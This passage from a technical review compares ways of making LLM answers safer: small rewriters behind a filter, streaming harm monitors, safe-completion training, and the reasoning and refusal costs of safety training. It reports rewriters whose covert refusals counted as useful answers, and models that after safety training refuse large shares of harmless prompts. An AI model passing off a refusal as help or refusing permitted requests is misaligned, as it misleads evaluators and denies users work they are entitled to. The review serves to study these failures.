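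Some of the supposed rewrites were covert refusals. To find them, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge what four versions of the system did with the 230 flagged answers in the public test. Content preservation is measured by embedding similarity, and quality is rated from 1 to 5. The last two columns leave out covert refusals.

| Router | Useful responses, of 230 | Covert refusals among rewrites | Content preservation | Quality |
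|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes only | 194 | 31 of 146 (21.2%) | 0.520 | 3.62 |
| Language model, with probes for the subject | 192 | 22 of 148 (14.9%) | 0.515 | 3.66 |
| Language model only | 195 | 22 of 148 (14.9%) | 0.517 | 3.67 |
| None, every flagged answer rewritten | 200 | 106 of 230 (46.1%) | 0.439 | 3.42 |

The version without a router ranks first on Usefulness and last on every other measure, so a developer who looked only at Usefulness would choose it. It has no refusal branch, so when the small model declines a request, its refusal is sent as a rewrite and gets credit for relevance if it stays on topic. The small differences among the other three versions mean little because they depend on a single automatic judge whose scores nobody checked against human ratings.

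Even in the version with probes, 84 of the 230 flagged answers became open refusals and 31 became covert ones. At most 115, or half, became real rewrites. Their average similarity to the originals was about 0.52. A similarity score is hard to interpret alone, as the Hebrew sentence pairs showed, but a copy with a few words changed would score much higher.

The team also read 109 outputs from the main test. Of these, 72 were refusals, which averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the original answers. About two in five refusals contained "violates our policy", and nearly as many contained "I can't assist". The other 37 outputs were real rewrites, which averaged 248 words, down from 382. Reviewers found that these kept the harmless part of the request, often in more general terms. Losing a third of the words may do no harm if those words were unsafe or padding.

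In some answers related to self-harm, though, the rewrite dropped a hotline or other crisis resource that the first version had included. Hu and colleagues didn't count how many first versions contained such information, so the rate of loss is unknown. This is still the audit's most worrying finding, because the missing text was there for safety, and a response without it can pass the filter and count as useful. A developer could guard against this loss with a simple check that any helpline in the first answer also appears in the final one.

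### Why a small rewriter matched GPT-5

Hu and colleagues compared 11 rewriting designs on the main benchmark, this time grading the rewrites automatically. With the same fast router, Qwen3-4B reached a Usefulness of 94.8% and GPT-5 95.0%, and the filter blocked three rewrites from each. Across all 11 designs, Usefulness ranged only from 94.1% to 95.0% and Harmful Exposure from 2.40% to 2.56%.

These results don't show that a model with four billion parameters edits as well as GPT-5. Of the 1,130 answers that the filter let through, 30 were harmful and 29 were irrelevant, and no rewriter could change those. The highest possible Usefulness was therefore 95.3%, and every design came close to it. When most refusals count as successes and the filter decides which answers need work, a better rewriter can hardly score higher. Finer measures do separate rewriters by size, as *PolicyMem*'s ratings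 of the two prompted Qwen3 models showed.

The designs differed greatly in speed. The team timed each one 30 times, from the flag to the end of the rewrite.

| Router | Rewriter | Mean time for routing | Mean time for writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Qwen3-4B | 0.06 s | 0.41 s | 0.47 s |
| Language model | Qwen3-4B | 13.05 s | 0.70 s | 13.76 s |
| Probes | GPT-5 | 0.06 s | 17.68 s | 17.74 s |
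| Language model | GPT-5 | 12.11 s | 16.00 s | 28.11 s |

GPT-5-mini took far longer to choose the branch and the subject than the small rewriter took to write the text. A version in which Qwen3-4B did both in a single call took about 1.5 seconds. With probes as the router and GPT-5 as the rewriter, the first token took about 16.3 of the 17.7 seconds to appear, presumably because GPT-5 reasons before it writes. Because the designs scored so similarly, the team chose the fastest, which was sensible on their measures.

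Selective rewriting spreads this time over all prompts. The filter flagged 9.6% of answers in the main test, so the average cost per prompt was

0.096 × 0.467 s ≈ 0.045 s

In the public test, rewriting took longer (1.597 seconds on average), but the filter flagged only 4.07% of answers, so rewriting added an average of 0.065 seconds per answer. Only users whose answers are flagged wait for the rewrite, and they wait the full time. These figures leave out the time taken by both filter checks. Every answer needs a check, and calls to the Azure filter averaged between 1.1 and 2.2 seconds in this study, mostly because of the network, so checking an answer could take longer than rewriting it.

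### Rewriting some answers or all of them

*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares selective rewriting directly with always-on rewriting. Its system is for teenage users and flags refusals as well as unsafe answers, on the grounds that a flat refusal can leave a young person in distress without help. The researchers collected 2,052 answers from four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, mostly to prompts from two child-safety benchmarks.

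| System | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.22% | 11.65% |
| Every answer rewritten | 0.73% | 9.11% |
| Only flagged answers rewritten | 0.39% | 3.75% |

Selective rewriting did better on both counts, and the results for individual models show why. Before rewriting, GPT-OSS-20B gave two refusals and four unsafe answers to 513 prompts. After the rewriter processed every answer, there were 31 refusals, at least 25 of which replaced acceptable answers. Refusals also rose for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 25%, but fell for the other two models.

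The comparison favours the selective system, however. Its 85 remaining failures all came from the 262 flagged answers. The other 1,790 had already passed the safety and refusal checks, and the system left them unchanged, so they automatically counted as successes. Always-on rewriting could only lose points on those answers. An and colleagues used an automatic classifier, Llama Guard, to judge safety, so harmful answers that it missed would not show up in the table. The human labels in the Microsoft and Goodfire study revealed 30 such answers in the main test. Always-on rewriting might have caught some of them, which is the only real argument for sending every answer through the rewriter, but neither study tested this.

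A more practical difference between the two systems is how they treat refusals. Refusals contain nothing for the Azure filter to flag, so it let through 19 generic ones from the upstream models, including GPT-4's one-line refusal to help with an article about carrying out a mass shooting. A rewriter could have added a reason and an alternative, such as responsible reporting on gun violence. Flagging refusals too recovers some of the benefit that Aligner got from expanding GPT-4's curt replies, without sending every answer to the rewriter.

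The qualities a filter checks for can matter as much as its strictness. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) scored 4,276 answers from four commercial models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight qualities such as safety, transparency and inclusivity. The 426 answers with an overall score below 7 out of 10 went to a separate safety-tuned open model, which had up to three attempts to raise the score. Most of the 426 were about code or law, and few can have been dangerous, since only 0.9% of all the answers failed on safety itself.

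After rewriting, 96.9% of the flagged answers passed, but their average utility rating fell from 4.70 to 3.65. GPT-5.2 rated utility from 1 to 5, based on qualities such as specificity and completeness. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, so they had little reason to exaggerate the loss. When the original models revised their own answers with the same feedback, utility stayed high at 4.78, but only 60.3% passed.

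## The time and computing a second model adds

Selective rewriting can slow down answers that the filter never flags, because the system may have to hold back every answer until the filter has checked it.

### From the question to the first visible word

A rewritten answer takes five steps. The upstream model writes its answer, a filter checks it, the rewriter reads the question and the answer, the rewriter writes its own version, and the filter checks that version. An always-on system skips the first check.

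A language model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters processed existing tokens 6.8 to 303 times faster than they generated the same number, with the largest gains on long passages. The rewriter therefore needs only a fraction of a second to read a normal answer, and most of the delay comes from the two writing steps.

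Suppose the upstream model writes 600 tokens at 80 tokens per second, which takes 7.5 seconds. A small rewriter that writes 250 tokens per second adds 2.4 seconds if its version is the same length. The table leaves out the time for queueing, reading and filter checks.

| System | First word appears | Last word appears |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream model alone, shown as it writes | Almost at once | 7.5 s |
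| Filter checks the whole answer and does not flag it | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Rewriter's version, shown as it writes | 7.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Rewriter's version, held back for re-screening | 9.9 s | 9.9 s |

Without a rewriter, a user can read the answer as the model writes it, and at 80 tokens per second the text appears faster than anyone can read. Adding a rewriter increases the total time by about a third, but it increases the wait for the first word from almost nothing to as much as 9.9 seconds. A faster rewriter could not reduce that wait below 7.5 seconds, because the upstream model takes that long to finish.

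Two calls to the Azure filter, which Hu and colleagues measured at 1.1 to 2.2 seconds each, would raise the longest wait to between 12.1 and 14.3 seconds. A rewriter also takes longer if it adds text. Lengthening the answer by 61%, as Aligner did on average with GPT-4's answers, would increase the writing time from 2.4 to 3.9 seconds.

The extra wait is less noticeable when the first model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 reasoned for about 16 seconds when Hu and colleagues used it as a rewriter. If the first model took that long, the second would lengthen the user's wait from about 16 seconds to about 26.

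### Correcting one sentence at a time

Stream Aligner, the sentence-by-sentence method, lets the rewriter start as soon as the upstream model has written one sentence. If the sentences in the worked case average 25 tokens, the first one takes 0.3 seconds to write and 0.1 to rewrite, so the user sees it after 0.4 seconds. The whole answer still takes 9.9 seconds, because each model has to wait for the other.

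Lou and colleagues found that the wait for the first token was ten times longer with Aligner than with Stream Aligner. This ratio should grow with the length of the answer, since Aligner needs the whole answer before it can start and Stream Aligner needs only one sentence. In their tests, Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token, which they attribute to the small model writing more of the text. Alternating between the two models would not save time by itself, so other systems that do this may not be faster per token.

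Answer quality depended heavily on the number of correction rounds. Lou and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter rewriter behind Llama2-70B-Chat and scored its answers against the upstream model's own by wins minus losses. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in round three and fell to 9.9% by round ten, as the answers became too wordy. Harmlessness was negative in six of the 11 rounds they list, including −30.6% in the first, and peaked at 36.0% in round seven. The paper's abstract reports the gains from round seven, when helpfulness was 41.2%. Ordinary Aligner scored 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness in the same comparison. Lou and colleagues blame the fluctuations partly on unstable evaluation, but a safety method that makes answers more harmful after some rounds needs careful testing.

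Stream Aligner doesn't need the upstream model's weights or probabilities, but it does need an interface that lets the model continue from an edited, unfinished answer, which not every commercial model offers. A 24-sentence answer would take 24 separate requests, each with its own network delay. Once a sentence is on the screen, the system can't take it back if a later sentence shows it was part of something harmful.

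### Choosing between the upstream model's tokens

The Residual Alignment Model, which Liu and colleagues proposed as a rival to Aligner, corrects the text token by token. At each step, the upstream model draws several candidates for the next token. A small aligner gives each candidate a weight, and the system picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Both models then continue from the chosen token. The probability of a token y is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

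P(y) ∝ P_upstream(y) × P_aligner(y)

For example, ten draws might produce "can" seven times and "shouldn't" three times. If the aligner gives "can" a probability of 0.1 and "shouldn't" 0.6, their total weights are 0.7 and 1.8, so the system picks "shouldn't" 72% of the time.

The first word can appear almost at once, because the answer doesn't have to be finished before correction starts. At the speeds in the worked case, running the two models one after the other would again take 9.9 seconds. But the aligner's probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the models could run at the same time, which would take close to 7.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues designed the method to reduce the wait for the first token but report no timings.

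The basic method needs only the sampled candidates, but Liu and colleagues add a safeguard for small aligners that also needs the upstream model's probabilities. It ignores the aligner whenever the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ, exceeds 0.1. The researchers treat a large difference as a sign that the aligner has gone wrong. But the models should also differ when the upstream model is about to write something harmful, so the safeguard could switch off the correction when the user needs it.

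The two models must also share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues concede that this makes the method hard to use with closed models, because their vocabularies may be secret and there may be no small model from the same family to train. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different vocabularies. A developer would need to control the upstream model at every token, which an ordinary commercial interface does not allow.

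### Checking unfinished answers

In a selective system, most users wait only for the filter, so a filter that can judge unfinished answers would remove most of the delay. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues trained such a filter, the Streaming Content Monitor. It judges each token as the upstream model writes it and stops the answer once it has judged a set number harmful. For the training data, a language model marked harmful sentences in 29,000 question-answer pairs, and the team labelled the content words in those sentences, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful.

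The monitor's F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was above 0.95 after it had seen 18% of the tokens on average. The special training probably helped. ModernBERT, a general language model that the team trained to judge complete answers, scored 0.964 on them but 0.932 on unfinished ones.

In the worked case, 18% of the answer is 108 tokens, which the upstream model writes in 1.35 seconds. The user may therefore see part of a harmful answer before the filter stops it, unless the system delays the text. In the team's data, harmful words were spread roughly evenly over the answers, so some will appear only after most of the text is on the screen. A developer can set the monitor to stop after fewer harmful tokens, but it will then stop more harmless answers.

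If the upstream model stops early, the rewriter also has less to work from. Given only the first 108 tokens, it has to write most of the answer from its own knowledge, and the user loses the benefit of the stronger model. The system could instead let the upstream model finish its answer, hidden from the user, and then rewrite all of it. Users with flagged answers would wait as long as before, but everyone else could read without delay.

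### Reusing what the upstream model has already read

When a language model processes a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. A separate rewriter has different weights, so it cannot use the upstream model's cache and has to compute its own keys and values for the conversation.

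Ordinary LoRA adapters, a common kind of small add-on to a model's weights, have the same problem. If X is a layer's input and W the weights that produce the keys, the adapter adds a trained change Δ, and the keys become X(W + Δ) instead of XW. The values can change in the same way, so the stored ones no longer fit. An activated LoRA adapter applies the change only after a marker in the text:

- before the marker, K = XW
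- after the marker, K = X(W + Δ)

The question and the first answer come before the marker, so the adapter can use the keys and values the upstream model has already stored.

According to *Activated LoRA* (2025), the work for the first token grows with the number of cached tokens multiplied by the number of new ones if the adapter is activated LoRA, and with the square of the total number of tokens if it is ordinary LoRA. For 5,000 cached tokens and 10 new ones, the two figures are 50,000 and about 25 million. The difference in seconds is smaller because a model does much of this work in parallel.

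Campbell and colleagues at IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, built activated adapters of this kind and tested them in five-turn conversations with a 2-billion-parameter Granite model on a consumer graphics card. The time to the first token stayed constant from turn to turn. With ordinary LoRA adapters, it grew as the conversation got longer, because the system had to reread everything twice per turn, once to identify the harm and once to correct it.

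Campbell and colleagues also expect a speed-up of 7 to 20 times over ordinary LoRA, but they base this on earlier work on activated LoRA and did not measure it in their own system. They did not compare their system's speed with that of a separate small rewriter like Aligner.

The largest published speed-ups come from very short outputs. In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that activated adapters were up to 58 times faster overall than ordinary ones, and over 100 times faster to the first token. The prompts had about 65,000 tokens and the adapters wrote only 16, enough for a verdict on an answer but not for a rewrite. When many long requests arrived close together, the cache filled up and the speed-up shrank.

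For a full rewrite, an adapter can be slower than a separate small model because it runs on the upstream model and writes at that model's speed. In the worked case, it would take another 7.5 seconds to write 600 tokens, compared with 2.4 seconds for the small rewriter. To make up the difference, it would have to save more than five seconds of reading, which is likely only in very long conversations. The adapter that identifies the harm has a clearer advantage because it produces a single output.

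Activated adapters also can't correct closed models, because they need the upstream model's weights.

### Using the first answer as a draft

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a method that takes little computing to propose the next few tokens. The model checks them all in one run and keeps those before the first mismatch. The output is the same as in ordinary generation, apart from rare differences due to rounding. When a rewriter mostly copies the first answer, that answer already provides good proposals.

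*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), which applies this idea to code repair, gives a formula for the speed:

speed ∝ [1 − (1 − D)^(K+1)] / D

Here D is the share of the text that changes and K is the number of tokens proposed per run. The right-hand side is the average number of tokens gained per run. With K = 10, it is 8.6 if 5% of the text changes and 2.0 if half of it does.

The closest test to a safety rewriter comes from grammar correction. In *Instantaneous Grammatical Error Correction with Shallow Aggressive Decoding*, Sun, Ge and colleagues (2021) used each original sentence as the draft of its correction. Their model copied the original until a word needed to change, wrote token by token until its latest words matched a unique place in the original, then resumed copying from there. It corrected 1,381 sentences in 54 seconds instead of 328, with identical results. In their examples, correction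 was 16.7 times faster for a long sentence that needed no change, but only 1.4 times faster for a sentence with an edit ratio of 0.41.

An always-on rewriter would benefit most, since most of the answers it handles need little or no change. A selective rewriter would gain less, because the genuine rewrites in Hu and colleagues' audit probably shared few long passages with the originals. A sixfold speed-up, as in the grammar test, would cut the rewriting time in the worked case from 2.4 to 0.4 seconds, but the user would still wait 7.9 seconds for a re-screened answer.

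Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several speculative decoding methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The speed-up generally shrank as the server handled more requests at once, because it had less spare capacity for checking guesses. Copying from the prompt was usually weaker than the other methods but did well on code editing, where the output repeats much of the input. Long inputs can also reduce the speed-up. In *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), copying from the prompt produced about 2.9 tokens per run on both short and long tasks, but the speed-up fell from 1.13 times on short tasks to 1.05 times on long ones.

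Copying helps much less when the output is new text. Zheng and Li (2026), in *CoPyro*, measured overall speed-ups of only 1.19 to 1.29 times from copying alone on mathematics, code and chat. Saving time does not always save energy. Van den Bosch (2026), in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, found that on medical and legal text, methods that always proposed a draft were 14% faster than ordinary generation but used as much energy per token. Methods that skipped the draft when the evidence for it was weak did save energy.

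Some commercial services offer draft reuse too. With OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs*, a developer can send the expected text as a draft with the request, but pays for rejected tokens as if the model had written them. According to Microsoft's *predicted outputs* guide, a large request can become slower if the model rejects more of the draft than it accepts.

Speculative decoding produces the same text that the rewriter would have written alone, so it doesn't prevent any of the rewriter's mistakes. Liu's Copy-as-Decode could prevent some of them as well as save time. The model writes instructions such as "copy lines 3 to 8", and a program inserts those lines exactly, so a dose or a "not" in a copied line cannot change. In 482 examples of edited text and code, 74% to 98% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, were in lines that a program could have copied.

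However, the model has to choose the right lines. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers by up to one, the share of exactly correct results fell from 100% to 15.5%. A small trained model got only 12% to 17% of its test cases exactly right, so it is not yet a working editor.

### Training once, running on every answer

Training a rewriter takes little computing, but running it on every answer adds computing each time. Liu and colleagues estimate that training a model on a text takes three times as much computing as running the model on it. By that estimate, one pass through Aligner's roughly 50,000 training examples would take as much computing as rewriting about 150,000 answers of similar length.

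If the rewriter has 7 billion parameters and the upstream model 70 billion, the rewriter needs about a tenth as much computing per token. But it processes 1,300 tokens per answer (the question, the first answer and its own version), while the upstream model processes 700. Rewriting therefore adds about 19% to the computing for each answer.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 50,000 question-answer pairs of this length would take about five times as much computing as training the rewriter, but would add no computing to later answers. On these assumptions, an always-on rewriter would have used more computing in total than training the larger model after about 660,000 answers, which a popular chatbot can produce in a day. A selective rewriter that handled one answer in 875, the flagging rate in Hu and colleagues' replay of real traffic, would reach that point only after about 575 million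 answers, not counting the computing used by the filter.

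## Training the strong model or letting it revise itself

A developer can also reduce harm by training the strong model to answer safely, or by having it revise its own draft, alone or with comments from a weaker model. In both cases, the user reads only text that the strong model wrote, so no weaker model has to reproduce the facts.

| Approach | Final writer | Main risks | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
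| Safety training | Strong model | Weaker reasoning, refusals of harmless requests | None |
| Self-revision | Strong model | New errors, harm that the model overlooks twice | A second full answer |
| Revision with a weaker critic | Strong model | Misleading comments, good advice ignored | The comments and a second full answer |
| Rewriting | Small model | New errors, lost detail, covert refusals | A second answer, written faster |

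### Rewarding help within safety limits

For years, developers trained models to either answer a request or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. It had learned to judge the user's intent from the wording, although the answer would be equally dangerous either way.

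OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a question and the written safety policy for the question's subject, then writes its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI trains the new model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. The examples include full answers, general answers without operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative.

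The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = h × s

Here s is the answer's safety, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and h is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would earn a reward of 0. A flat refusal and a general answer with safe suggestions might both score 1 for safety, but if the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the general answer scores 0.6, they earn 0.1 and 0.6. The model therefore earns the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows.

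OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour, which had ruled out anything close to advice on wrongdoing. The policy now rules out text that would make harm materially easier. The model can now give a broad overview of well-known methods when a user asks how car thieves work.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. In the first pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point on malicious prompts and slightly on the others. GPT-5 Thinking was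 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the last column, the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
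| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The large gain on malicious prompts should be read with the same caution as the Usefulness figures for selective rewriting. On the helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2 and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3, so much of the gain probably comes from better refusals. The graders also rated helpfulness only for safe answers, so the averages for the two models cover different sets of answers. The main experiments did not test mathematics, coding or other general abilities, so they do not measure the alignment tax.

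Even so, the results weaken one argument for rewriters, that they can expand a curt refusal. A model with safe-completion training already gives a reason and an alternative, and it writes them with its full knowledge of the subject.

### Learning from its own better answers

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain and suggest alternatives instead of simply refusing. In one method, SHARD, a model produces its own training examples. It first rewrites a sensitive question to express a plausible harmless need, then uses the new question to improve its original answer. If a judge model finds the new answer more helpful, the researchers train the model on the original question paired with that answer. After training, the model can give this kind of answer in one pass.

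*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B improved most from training on its own answers. The judge found its new answers more helpful than its original ones in 89.7% of comparisons and less helpful in 9.1%. When a 122-billion-parameter model wrote the training answers instead, the figures were 83.4% and 16.3%. The researchers suggest a model learns more easily from text in its own style. The two Mistral models did not clearly improve from training on their own answers.

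The judge found almost no change in harmlessness, and a separate safety classifier passed at least 91.5% of each model's answers. In a sample of 50 comparisons, the judge's verdicts on helpfulness matched those of most human annotators only 75.5% of the time, though two other judge models supported the overall result.

The benefit depended on how harmful the prompt looked. In a test of the rewriting procedure before training, the new answers to the most harmful prompts won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4%, averaged over the seven models. On harmless prompts they won 31.9% and lost 32.0%, because the original models already answered those directly and there was little to improve. The argument for selective rewriting is similar, but here each model edited its own answers.

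### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and safety training can disrupt it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Safety Tax* how severe this can be. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safer responses. One set of responses had a short, fixed line of thinking followed by a refusal. The other came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about safety. The reasoning score averages two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

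| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After safety training on direct refusals | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Training on direct refusals removed nearly all the harm but left the model worse at these tests than it was before it learned to reason. The training was extreme, since the model saw the same 1,000 examples five times with no ordinary questions mixed in. A developer who trained a model this way would notice the damage at once.

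Later studies attribute much of the loss to training text unlike the model's own. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the further the training data was from what the model would write, the more reasoning ability the model lost. Rewriting the direct refusals in the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over training on the original refusals.

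In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own safety examples. They told the model that a question was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier passed, and trained the model on them without the instruction. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, while its average reasoning score rose from 76.08 to 78.42. When Qwen3-1.7B instead learned from responses written by a different model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

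The rise for Qwen3-8B is probably not a real improvement. It comes mostly from GPQA, where the score rose from 50.69 to 59.67. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a GPQA score of 58.8 for the same model before any extra safety training. Lee and colleagues' low starting score may therefore come from how they ran the test, but their results still show little or no loss.

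Fu and colleagues trained models on text that the models themselves wrote during training. At each token, a frozen copy of the model with a safety instruction in its prompt supplies target probabilities. Training changes little where the model and the frozen copy agree. They disagree most in the first ten tokens or so, where the model starts to comply or refuse, so training mostly changes that part of the answer. The table gives averages before and after this training. The reasoning score covers mathematics, science and programming. False refusals are refusals of harmless prompts.

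| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 → 48.0 | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 → 72.0 | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 → 86.6 | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 → 60.9 | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.7% → 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 → 71.8 | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.3% → 4.1% |

Scores on both mathematics tests fell for all five models. Qwen3-0.6B lost 7.1 and 11.6 points, while Qwen3-8B lost only 0.4 and 0.6. The average scores of the two larger Qwen models still rose because their programming scores improved.

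The newest method, published in November 2026, changes the training step itself. Let g_r be the change to the weights that would most improve reasoning, and g_s the change that would most improve safety. If their dot product is negative, the safety step would make reasoning worse, so the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. For example, if g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (1, −1), the corrected step is (1, 0). A small enough step in that direction leaves the reasoning objective unchanged, but larger steps can still harm it somewhat.

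*SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after training, average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion one and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion one. The score of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3 after training.

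### Refusing harmless requests

Newer methods have therefore removed most of the reasoning loss in these open models, but they have done less to prevent false refusals. Sun and colleagues tested one of their models on three sets of harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. It refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 47.67% afterwards. Adding harmless prompts to the training data lowered the rate to 22.33%, nearly five times the original rate, but also lowered average safety from 99.0% to 96.1%.

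The published safety scores for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of the version that refused 47.67% of these prompts, so the model's published reasoning result also appears to come from that version, not the more usable one.

A model can also keep its reasoning ability and still become much less useful. After Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on direct refusals, its reasoning score rose slightly, but it refused 37.6% of harmless prompts on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. Their own method raised the rate only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Fu and colleagues tested the same model after their version of that training, and it refused 1.3% of XSTest prompts but 14.9% of a second set of harmless ones. A low refusal rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that the problem is solved. Researchers write these prompts to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals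 than these rates.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the alignment tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning that safety training can improve other abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Both descriptions fit these results better than the idea that safety always comes with a fixed loss of usefulness.

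The tax can affect every answer, including answers to harmless mathematics questions, because safety training changes the model that writes them all. A selective rewriter can damage only the answers flagged for it. At the flagging rate in Hu and colleagues' replay of real traffic, even one that ruined every answer it received would lower accuracy by only 0.11 points, less than the 0.4 points Qwen3-8B lost on school mathematics after safety training. An always-on rewriter handles every answer, and at the invented rates used earlier it would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 95% by 1.4 points.

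But the selective rewriter's small loss comes with less protection, because it cannot correct harm that the filter misses. Most companies also can't choose a rewriter instead of safety training, because the commercial models they use have already had it. A rewriter's losses therefore add to any alignment tax.

### The strong model as its own editor

In self-revision, the strong model checks its own draft and tries to write a better one. It has the same knowledge for both versions, so it should have little trouble reproducing a technical passage. But that knowledge also has the same gaps, and the model may overlook the same harm twice.

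Finding a mistake and fixing it are separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested a single attempt at revision without hints, in addition to the repeated revision described earlier. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, corrected five of its 30 wrong answers, or 17%. With so few errors, its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. All three models are old, and the study did not test safety.

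Verma and colleagues' test of RAIL Guard was closer to what a safety rewriter does. In that test, the models that revised their own flagged answers kept more of the useful content than the separate rewriter did, but fixed fewer of the faults.

Older tests of Aligner showed a similar trade-off with GPT-4. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with two kinds of prompt for getting a model to criticise and revise its own answer. One kind came from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. The table gives wins minus losses against each model's original answers.

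| Upstream model | Measure | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | 5.0% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |

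GPT-4 gained more helpfulness from revising its own answers (self-critique) than from Aligner, but more harmlessness from Aligner. The two smaller models gained slightly more helpfulness from Aligner, and self-critique made Beaver-7B's answers more harmful. These results would fit a pattern in which self-critique works better for stronger models, but one strong model isn't enough to establish it. The figures also compare each method only with the original answers, not with the other method.

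### Aligner against ordinary training

Ji and colleagues also compared rewriting with training the upstream model. They trained copies of Alpaca-7B with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or DPO, and left another copy untrained with Aligner behind it. Judges then compared the answers directly. On Aligner's own training data, the scores in Aligner's favour were:

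| Aligner compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| RLHF | +24.4% | +21.9% |
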